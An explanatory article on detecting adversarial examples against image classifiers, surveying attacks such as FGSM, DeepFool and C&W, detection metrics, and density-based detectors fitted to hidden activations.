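# Detecting adversarial examples with generative models of hidden activations

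## What are adversarial examples, and how is a detector of them judged?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. In the usual example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern that changed pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the example with the same confidence figures.

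Random noise seldom makes a classifier mislabel an image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out that classifiers mislabel adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is a much larger change. The attacker's pattern works because the attacker computes it from the network itself.

A defender can try to make the classifier classify adversarial examples correctly, or leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which is a rule that accepts or flags each input. One family of detectors looks for anything unusual in the numbers the classifier computes on the way to its answer.

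### The classifier as a chain of layers

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, and passes it through a chain of layers. If z₀ is the image and hₖ is the k-th layer, then

zₖ = hₖ(zₖ₋₁).

In the simplest kind of layer, hₖ multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. The vector zₖ is the layer's activation, or hidden state. The last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer because its activations feed the final classification step.

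That final step produces one score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits Z₁, Z₂, … into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + exp(Z₂) + …).

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 67%, 24% and 9%. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the points where the two largest logits tie form the decision boundary. The softmax output, which people read as confidence, is a poor way to detect adversarial examples, since the adversarial image classified as a gibbon scored 99.3%. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) notes that softmax confidence can be high for abnormal inputs too, if they lie far from the decision boundary.

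A generative model learns how data are distributed, so it can score how typical a new point is, whereas a classifier learns which class goes with an input. The simplest generative model is the Gaussian, or bell curve. A Gaussian fitted to the heights of a thousand adults gives 1.7 metres a high density and 2.4 metres almost none. A Gaussian can also describe vectors, using a mean vector and a matrix that records the spread in each direction, and several Gaussians can be combined into a more flexible mixture model. Other models give a substitute for density. An autoencoder, for instance, is a network that compresses a vector and then rebuilds it, and its reconstruction error (the distance between the vector and the rebuilt copy) tends to be large for vectors unlike those it trained on. Any of these models can be fitted to the activations that ordinary images produce, without examples of attacks,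 and then used to score how ordinary the network's internal state is on a new image.

### The image collections

Nearly all the experiments use a handful of public datasets.

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes.
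- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has small colour photographs of digits on buildings.
- ImageNet has much larger photographs, and the usual task on it has 1,000 classes.

MNIST is easier to classify than CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner (2017) report in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that an ordinary network reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, while a larger network reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10. They also warn against judging a defence on MNIST alone, since it seems to have somewhat different security properties.

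### How attackers compute the change

An attack needs a measure of the difference δ between the altered image x′ and the original x. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that changed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no such norm matches human perception perfectly, and they use all three because earlier work did. An attack is targeted if it aims at a particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

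The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which turned the panda into a gibbon, takes one step. Training a network requires a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the network does badly on image x with true class y. Someone who trains the network follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, downhill. The attacker takes the gradient with respect to the pixels and goes uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

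FGSM changes every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε, up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose one score in the network is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. Changing each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with n even when ε is fixed. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so with weights of average size 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the score moves by about 3. If that score is a logit, the odds of its class change by a factor of more than twenty. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on MNIST, with ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white, FGSM fooled one network on 89.4% of images, and the network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

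A single step assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, and over longer distances it does not. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the step at a smaller size α, in what they called the basic iterative method (BIM):

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x.

The clip operation pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or out of the valid range. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they set α to 1, and at ε = 16 they took 20 steps. They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but raising ε had almost no further effect until about 32, because past a certain point the single step mostly adds noise to the image. BIM made finer changes and reduced accuracy more than FGSM for ε below 48.

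Projected gradient descent (PGD), as described by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is nearly the same procedure as BIM. After each step, the attack projects the image back onto the nearest point in a set of allowed perturbations, for example everything within ε of x in the max norm. Unlike BIM, PGD begins at a random point inside the set, and the attacker can run it many times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they say that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

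FGSM, BIM and PGD all spend a fixed budget. DeepFool has none, and looks for the smallest change that will do. For a linear classifier that separates two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest change in the L2 norm runs straight to the boundary, and it has an exact formula:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

A deep network is not linear, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces it at each step with its linear approximation at the current point. For each rival class, the algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the rival's score and the current class's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. It moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats until the label changes. It then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just across the boundary. On the networks tested, fewer than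 three rounds were usually enough.

We can compare DeepFool and FGSM on a linear classifier with two inputs and weights (3, 4), starting from a point whose score is 5. The squared length of the weights is 25, so DeepFool's step is −(5/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). This step has length 1 and lowers the score by 3·0.6 + 4·0.8 = 5, to zero. Multiplying the step by 1.02 takes the score to −0.1. FGSM lowers both inputs by the same ε, which lowers the score by 7ε, so it needs ε just above 5/7, or about 0.714. The length of that step is about 1.01.

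DeepFool's perturbation is slightly smaller in the L2 norm, and FGSM's is smaller in the max norm because DeepFool changes one input by 0.8. For a linear classifier, FGSM is the best possible attack in the max norm. The two L2 lengths are this close only because the weights are nearly equal. If 100 pixels out of 10,000 carried equal weight and the others carried almost none, FGSM would still change all 10,000, and its perturbation would be about ten times as long as DeepFool's in the L2 norm.

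Real networks are more like the lopsided case, and FGSM also uses the same ε on every image, including those that need far less. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM the smallest ε that fooled a network on 90% of images, then measured the average L2 norm of each method's changes as a share of the image's own L2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average was 2.3% for DeepFool and 12% for FGSM. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, it was 0.19% and 4.7%, a factor of about 25. Even in the max norm, FGSM's changes were roughly two to three times as large as those from a version of DeepFool adapted to that norm.

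The attack of Carlini and Wagner, C&W for short, also seeks a minimal change, but by brute optimisation. In its L2 form it searches for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g = max(b − a, −κ).

Here a is the logit of the target class, and b is the largest of the other logits. While b exceeds a, the second term pushes the input towards the target class. The first term keeps the change small throughout, and the constant c balances the two. If c is too small, the label never changes. If c is too large, the search moves to the target class with little regard for the size of the change. The attacker therefore chooses c by binary search. In the tests used to select this objective, each image took 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps per round. To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over v.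 It uses logits instead of softmax probabilities because the probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single c would suit them all.

The number κ controls confidence. At κ = 0, nothing pushes the search further once the target class ties for the highest score, so the resulting image usually lies close to the decision boundary, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) observes. A larger κ moves the image deeper into the wrong class but requires a larger change. The C&W attack became known for succeeding on 100% of images against defensive distillation, a retraining method that had reportedly cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%.

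### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector that uses a generative model computes a suspicion score for each input, such as the negative logarithm of the density that the model assigns to the input's activations, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The detector's true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

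Designers often set the threshold from clean data. In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties of Deep Neural Networks*, Zheng and Hong (2018) set theirs to keep 95% or 99% of the clean training images, accepting false alarms on the other 5% or 1%. A detector fitted and calibrated without any adversarial examples is a clean-only detector. An attack-trained detector uses adversarial examples to help set its weights or decision rule, even if its density models were fitted only to clean data. This gives it an advantage in a test against the same attack, so the two kinds should not be ranked together.

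Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so papers usually report a single number that covers all thresholds, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). This is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing at random gives 50%. For example, if three clean images score 1, 2 and 4, and three adversarial ones score 3, 5 and 6, the adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 89%.

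A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. Lee and colleagues tested their detector on a related task, spotting images from a dataset the network had not trained on, and its simplest version reached an AUROC of 93.9%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, it caught 54.5% of those from the other dataset. AUROC counts every threshold equally, including many that nobody would use because they flag a third or half of all clean inputs.

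Lee and colleagues count clean inputs as "positive", so their true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate is what is more commonly called the detection rate at 5% false alarms. Their introduction gives this rate as 95.8% on C&W attacks, but their results table lists 95.8% for the same case as an AUROC. Papers also differ in which inputs they count. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a survey of detectors, computes the detection rate only over attacks that fooled the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, 2020) does the same, and also keeps only the clean and noisy images that the classifier gets right. A detector in use would also meet the excluded inputs, which may well look more unusual than the ones counted.

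By these measures, DeepFool is consistently harder to detect than FGSM. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, a common design of image network, the clean-only detector of Wójcik and colleagues had an AUROC of 98.0% against FGSM and 61.9% against DeepFool. An attack-trained detector from Lee and colleagues scored 99.9% and 77.6% on the same two attacks. The most likely reason is that DeepFool makes smaller changes to the image. FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget and often pushes the image well past the decision boundary, while DeepFool stops just across it. Wójcik and colleagues fitted autoencoders to the activations of several layers, then took single images and gradually strengthened the perturbation. The reconstruction error tended to grow with the perturbation, as the activations moved further from any that clean images produce.

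Zheng and Hong tuned FGSM and DeepFool to a similar strength, so that the classifier still got about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images right under either attack. Their detector scored almost the same on both, with 87.5% for FGSM and 87.6% for DeepFool. This was a different detector on a different network, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the size of the change matters more than which attack produced it.

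None of these figures takes account of how rare attacks are. Take a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, and suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are attacks, and the detector catches 950. The remaining 999,000 are clean, and it flags 49,950 of them. So of 50,900 alarms, 950 are real, a little under 2%. In general, if π is the share of attacks among all inputs,

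share of alarms that are real = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Cutting false alarms to 1% raises the share to about 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall below one in 1,000. The AUROC is blind to all this, because it does not depend on π.

False alarms can far outnumber detected attacks. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two detectors trained directly on adversarial examples and found that, on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of C&W attacks meant flagging 40% of clean images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than one in 500 flagged images would be an attack.

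Attackers can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly. If a detector catches 95% of adversarial images and its misses are independent, an attacker who submits 20 different ones has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

### What the attacker knows

The detection rates above all come from unaware attackers, who attack the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A transfer attacker knows what type of defence is in place but not its parameters, so they train a copy and attack that instead. The attack often works on the original too, because separately trained networks tend to share adversarial examples. An informed attacker knows the classifier and the detector in full and can search for an image that fools both at once. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack designed against a specific defence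 an adaptive attack. Informed attackers who design such attacks defeat many detectors.

The literature has no settled names for these roles.

| Attacker | Carlini and Wagner | Zheng and Hong | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | zero-knowledge | semi white-box; black-box | no/zero knowledge |
| Transfer | limited-knowledge | gray-box | limited knowledge |
| Informed | perfect-knowledge | no separate label | perfect knowledge |

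The colour terms cause most of the confusion because papers define them differently. In Zheng and Hong, a "semi white-box" attacker knows every detail of the classifier but nothing about the defence, while a "black-box" attacker also knows nothing about the defence and must use a substitute classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues use "gray box" and "semi-white box" as synonyms for an attacker who has the training data but doesn't know the classifier's architecture. Their definition doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the detector. So a paper that reports success against "gray-box" attacks may have tested a transfer attacker, or only one who is unaware of the detector and has limited knowledge of the classifier.

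Transfer attackers differ in strength. When the detector is a separate component, Carlini and Wagner give the attacker the real classifier and withhold only the detector. Zheng and Hong's "gray-box" attacker has the parameters of neither, so the example must transfer to an independently trained classifier and to its detector, which is much harder.

Carlini and Wagner also give a sensible order for the tests. The first is a strong attack by an unaware attacker, which any detector ought to catch. If the detector misses it, the other tests add nothing. If the detector catches it, the next test is the informed attacker. The transfer test is worth running only if the unaware attacker fails and the informed one succeeds, because keeping the detector's parameters secret matters only in that case.

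## Why model the activations rather than the images?

A generative model fitted to ordinary images could flag unlikely images without using the classifier's activations. Zheng and Hong model the activations instead, and give several reasons. Small changes to an image can grow as they pass through the layers. Activations often have fewer dimensions than images, and their distribution can be much simpler. And if the classifier mistakes a bird for an airplane, the bird's activations should look unusual compared with those of real airplanes. The detector depends most on this last premise, which is also the least certain.

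### How small changes grow

A unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs, so a perturbation η shifts it by w·η. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about a network's scores therefore also applies to hidden units. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs and every weight is 0.5 or −0.5. If FGSM targets this unit with ε = 0.01, the unit shifts by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. Random changes of ±0.01 mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only about 0.16. A real attack follows the gradient of the loss, which cannot align with the weights of every unit at once, so most units shift by less than 5.

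Whether a shift of 5 is large depends on how much the unit varies on ordinary images. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) relay an objection from Tanay and Griffin that if w·η grows with the number of inputs, so does w·x. Suppose each input to the unit above has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the inputs vary independently, the unit's standard deviation is about 4.7, and a shift of 5 is noticeable but not rare. If the inputs all rise and fall together in line with the weights, the unit's standard deviation is 150, and a shift of 5 is negligible.

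*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains adversarial examples differently. Ordinary images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. When a decision boundary lies close to this sheet at a slight tilt, a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. According to Metzen and colleagues' summary, this is most likely in directions where the data vary little. Adversarial examples would then be easier to detect than under the linear explanation, because even a small step in those directions amounts to many standard deviations.

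A change can also grow from one layer to the next. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, bounded this growth with Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant Lₖ of layer hₖ is the smallest number for which

‖hₖ(z + r) − hₖ(z)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

for every z and r. Replacing negative numbers with zero never increases a distance, so for a simple layer Lₖ is at most the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector, known as its spectral norm. Chaining the layers gives

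‖zₖ(x + η) − zₖ(x)‖ ≤ L₁L₂…Lₖ‖η‖.

For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, Szegedy and colleagues found upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. The product of these bounds through the penultimate layer is about 198,000, ignoring the network's normalisation steps.

This number is an upper bound, and the network may amplify an actual perturbation far less. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a change tenfold, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every change the same size. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how steeply the output of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, changes around 200,000 ImageNet images. The steepest slope was about 40 orders of magnitude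 below the product bound. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the two, and their other tests suggest that, near realistic images, it is close to the measured slope.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is not practical. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still gives the product of spectral norms as the standard bound for networks of linear and convolutional layers. Khromov and Singh note that vision transformers have no such bound. As Szegedy and colleagues say, a small bound guarantees that small perturbations have little effect, but a large one does not prove that adversarial examples exist. A large bound also does not prove that an attack will change the activations detectably.

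### Fewer dimensions and tighter clusters

A 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, while the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048. Fully describing the spread of a Gaussian takes one number for each dimension and one for each pair of dimensions, or about 11.3 billion numbers for the images and 2.1 million for the activations.

Whether the activations contain fewer numbers than the image depends on the layer. The first layer of VGG-16, another common classifier, outputs 64 numbers per pixel, over twenty times as many as the image has. Zheng and Hong model only fully connected layers, which come late in the network, because activations in convolutional layers also depend on position in the image.

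Late activations also tend to cluster by class. The final step computes each logit as a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, so training has to move the classes apart until these sums can separate them. Pixel values don't cluster this way, since moving a dog a few pixels to the left can change more of them than replacing it with a different animal of the same colour.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) compared modelling images with modelling activations, using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step and can also estimate likelihood. A model fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10 assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own images. A model fitted to the penultimate activations of a classifier distinguished the two datasets. The paper attributes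 the pixel model's failure to backgrounds and low-level features such as colour and texture, which dominate the likelihood of pixels.

The tests used unfamiliar images rather than attacks, and the results depended heavily on which network supplied the activations. With ImageNet as the ordinary data and four other datasets as the unfamiliar data, the average AUROC was 93.2% for activations from DINOv2 and 63.8% for those from MAE, though both networks were trained without labels. On one of the four datasets, the AUROC for MAE was 41.4%, which is worse than guessing.

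Even with a perfect density model, the choice of space matters. If a layer spreads out the points near A tenfold and leaves those near B alone, the density at A falls to a tenth. A can then go from likelier than B to less likely, although the images are the same. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make this point and also show when a low density is the best possible sign of an abnormal input. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the ratio

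r(x) = p_abnormal(x) / p_ordinary(x).

If abnormal inputs are spread evenly over the space, the numerator is constant, and ranking inputs by r is the same as ranking them by low ordinary density. Fitting a density to activations therefore assumes that abnormal inputs are spread more evenly in activation space than in pixel space. But an attacker has no reason to spread inputs evenly in either space.

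### Must a misread image have unusual activations?

Zheng and Hong fit a separate density model to each class and check an image against the model for the class that the classifier assigned to it. They plot the values of one hidden unit in a CIFAR-10 network for real airplane images and for altered images that the network misclassifies as airplanes. The two distributions clearly differ.

If a network mislabels a bird as an airplane, the bird's activations could be far from those of every real airplane or in the middle of their cluster, because the label constrains the activations only loosely. With ten classes, the label depends only on the differences between ten logits, and these depend on at most nine directions in the space of penultimate activations. If the layer has 512 units, the activations can vary along at least 503 other directions without changing the label. Along the directions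 that do affect the label, the activations only need to be on the airplane side of the decision boundaries.

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, examined where adversarial images fall in a network's activation space. They recorded activations at the first fully connected layer of a VGG network for 50,000 ImageNet images and 4,000 adversarial ones, made with the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues. They then used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them.

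In the two directions with the most variation, the adversarial activations lay among the ordinary ones, mostly near the centre. In the last 1,000 to 1,500 directions, where ordinary activations vary least, the adversarial ones were more spread out, and some lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean. A classifier that used those directions to detect adversarial examples was over 99% accurate. Li and Li abandoned it because those directions contribute almost nothing to the network's classification, so an attacker who knew of the defence could remove the unusual values and keep the wrong label.

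Carlini and Wagner found a clearer failure in a detector that takes an image's penultimate-layer activations and measures how densely those of training images from the predicted class surround them. On CIFAR-10, 80% of C&W images scored as more typical of their wrong class than the original images did of the correct one, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. The same detector did catch C&W images on MNIST, and Zheng and Hong's scores of about 87% on CIFAR-10 show that FGSM and DeepFool often produce unusual activations. Misclassified images therefore tend to have unusual activations under some attacks and density models, but not all.

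An attacker can also aim directly for ordinary activations. Li and Li cite a method by Sabour and colleagues that alters an image so that its convolutional outputs match chosen ones. These feature-matching attacks make an image's activations resemble those of a clean image from another class, which directly challenges the class-mismatch premise.

### Density models fitted to pixels

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial images occupy pockets of extremely low probability, so rare that test sets almost never contain one. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested this idea on pixels. They used a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from those before it, row by row, and multiplies the predictions:

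p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A PixelCNN trained on clean CIFAR-10 images typically assigned adversarial images a likelihood several orders of magnitude lower than that of clean ones. The adversarial images came from attacks on a separate classifier, with an ε of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

The test ranked each new image's likelihood against those of the N training images. If T training images are no likelier than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). For example, with 50,000 training images and T = 499, the p-value is about 1%. The test worked best on FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes, and less well on DeepFool and C&W.

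The PixelCNN also flagged images with random noise, which had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. It contains no information about the classifier, so unusual pixels lower the likelihood whether or not they affect the classification. Activations have an advantage here in principle, because random noise mostly cancels out in the weighted sums used to compute them.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato et al. (2018) confirmed the detection result and then broke the detector. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower score means a more likely image. Their PixelCNN averaged 3.02 on CIFAR-10 test images, and a threshold of 4.68 flagged 1% of clean images and 99.7% of adversarial images made with PGD. Over the 3,072 values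 in a CIFAR-10 image, the difference between 3.02 and 4.68 adds up to about 5,100 bits, so an image at the threshold is about 2⁵¹⁰⁰ times less likely than an average test image.

They then attacked as an informed attacker would, minimising

J(x) + λ · (−log p(x)),

where J falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake and λ sets the weight of the likelihood. PGD found images that fooled the classifier and had a higher likelihood than the originals. At the same threshold, the detector caught none of them.

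Song and colleagues' main proposal was to repair each image before classifying it, by moving it to a more likely image nearby. This defense also proved weak in Uesato and colleagues' replication, where it kept 75% accuracy under the strongest attack that Song and colleagues had tested, but only 10% under an attack that estimated gradients by trying small random changes.

These results are a weak argument for modeling activations rather than pixels. The attack on the detector uses gradient descent to raise the density score, and gradient descent can raise any differentiable density score, including one computed from activations.

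### Detectors trained on known attacks

A defender can also skip the density model and train a classifier to separate clean activations from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues trained a small detector network that branches off an image classifier at a middle layer. They tested it on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the image classifier's accuracy below 30%.

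With this approach, the detector's accuracy depends on which attacks it was trained on. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM but 61% on DeepFool, while one trained on DeepFool was 85% accurate on DeepFool and 84% on FGSM. But on CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool generalized poorly to other attacks.

Detectors trained with a small perturbation size ε also worked at a larger one, but those trained with a large ε often missed smaller perturbations. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the same weakness in a separate detector trained on the images themselves.

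Zheng and Hong cite worse results from an earlier test. Metzen and colleagues' detector, trained on one version of BIM, scored 98.2% on that version, 69.0% on FGSM, and 49.3% on both DeepFool and a weaker setting of BIM. Zheng and Hong therefore train their detector without any attacks, and its scores varied less from one attack to another.

Li and Li's final detector transferred better to a new kind of adversarial image, in at least one case. For each convolutional layer, it computes summary statistics of the activations, such as extremes and percentiles, and passes them to a linear classifier. If one layer's classifier labels an image clean with high confidence, the detector accepts it; otherwise, the image goes on to the next layer's classifier. Li and Li trained the detector on images from the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, and its AUROC on new images from that attack was 90.7% with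 AlexNet. On images made by an evolutionary algorithm, which were not used in training, the AUROC was 98.2%. But the evolved images look nothing like photographs, and Li and Li attribute the result to the images' unnatural statistics.

Strong attacks are hard to detect even when a detector has trained on them. Carlini and Wagner retrained Li and Li's detector on C&W images. At the first layer, it caught 56% of C&W images on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 40% of clean ones, and the full cascade flagged 98% of clean images. They also rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector, which caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against C&W, with an attacker unaware of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. Leaving attacks out of training does not solve this, since 80% of C&W images had more typical activations than their originals.

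Attackers who knew about the detector did better still. Metzen and colleagues modified BIM to follow the gradients of both the classifier and the detector, which reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance and kept the classifier's below 30%. After they trained the detector against this attack, its accuracy stayed above 70%. Carlini and Wagner then rebuilt the detector and evaded it completely with C&W. The average L2 change rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

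## How do Gaussian and kernel density models flag an attack?

Three detectors from 2017 and 2018 score activations with Gaussians, and they differ mainly in how many they use. Kernel density estimation centers a small round Gaussian on the activations of every training image. Zheng and Hong's I-defender fits a mixture of several Gaussians to each class. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to each class and gives them all the same shape. Using fewer Gaussians leaves less to estimate, but the detector then depends more on the activations matching the assumed shape.

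### Kernel density estimation

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, score an image by how closely training images of its predicted class surround it. The classifier first assigns the new image x to a class t. The detector then compares the penultimate activation φ(x) with the activations of all N training images x₁, …, x_N in class t:

density(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

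A training image with the same activation as x adds 1 to the sum, one at distance σ adds 0.37, and one at distance 2σ adds 0.018. The detector flags x if the negative logarithm of the density exceeds a threshold.

The bandwidth σ sets how widely each training image contributes to the density. If σ is too small, the density is high only very close to the training images, so new clean images get low density and look like attacks. If σ is too large, the density merges into a single broad peak that also covers adversarial activations. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the σ that maximises the likelihood of the training data. This works only if the sum for each image's density excludes that image, because otherwise the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks.

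The best bandwidth varies widely between networks. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) searched for the value that detected attacks best and found 3.79 on MNIST, 1.0 on SVHN and 0.26 on CIFAR-10. A training image at distance 1 counts 93% as much as a perfect match when the bandwidth is 3.79, but less than a millionth as much when it is 0.26.

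Feinman and colleagues assume that the clean activations of each class lie on a thin sheet and that adversarial ones lie off it. An adversarial activation far from the sheet of the class the network wrongly predicts has a low density and is easy to flag. Detection is much harder if the activation is in a pocket close to that sheet, or near the decision boundary where the sheets of both classes are close together.

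To catch some of these harder cases, they added a second score based on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. They kept dropout on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied. High variance suggests that the image lies in a region where the classifier is unsure.

As BIM perturbed a few MNIST digits step by step, their density under the true class fell, their density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. An attack therefore moves activations towards the wrong class, and the detector works only if they stop short of that class's dense regions.

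On MNIST, 95.6% of FGSM images had a lower density under their new class than the original images had under their correct class. On CIFAR-10, only 70.1% did. When BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, the density fell for 76.4% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 98.8% when BIM continued well past that point. By contrast, the dropout score worked poorly on these last images, rising for only 4.0% of them.

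Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score and outputs a probability that the image is adversarial. The combined detector's AUROC was 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, with both clean and noisy images counted as harmless. The logistic regression learned its weights from images made by the same attacks used in the test, although they describe the method in their abstract as "oblivious to the attack algorithm". A threshold on the density alone can be set using only clean images.

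Ma and colleagues tested kernel density by itself. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 64.9% against a one-step gradient attack and 91.4% against C&W. It did far worse in Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 test, where most C&W images scored as more typical than the originals.

### Measuring distance in units of spread

Kernel density uses round Gaussians, so each training image's influence fades at the same rate in every direction. Activations, however, vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance D takes account of this by measuring how far an activation z lies from a mean μ in units of the data's own spread:

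D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by its coordinate's variance.

Suppose a layer has two units whose clean activations are uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. The point (0, 0.5) has D² = (0.5/0.1)² = 25, and the point (2, 0) has D² = (2/1)² = 4. The second point is four times as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is much more typical because it lies two standard deviations out, while the first lies five.

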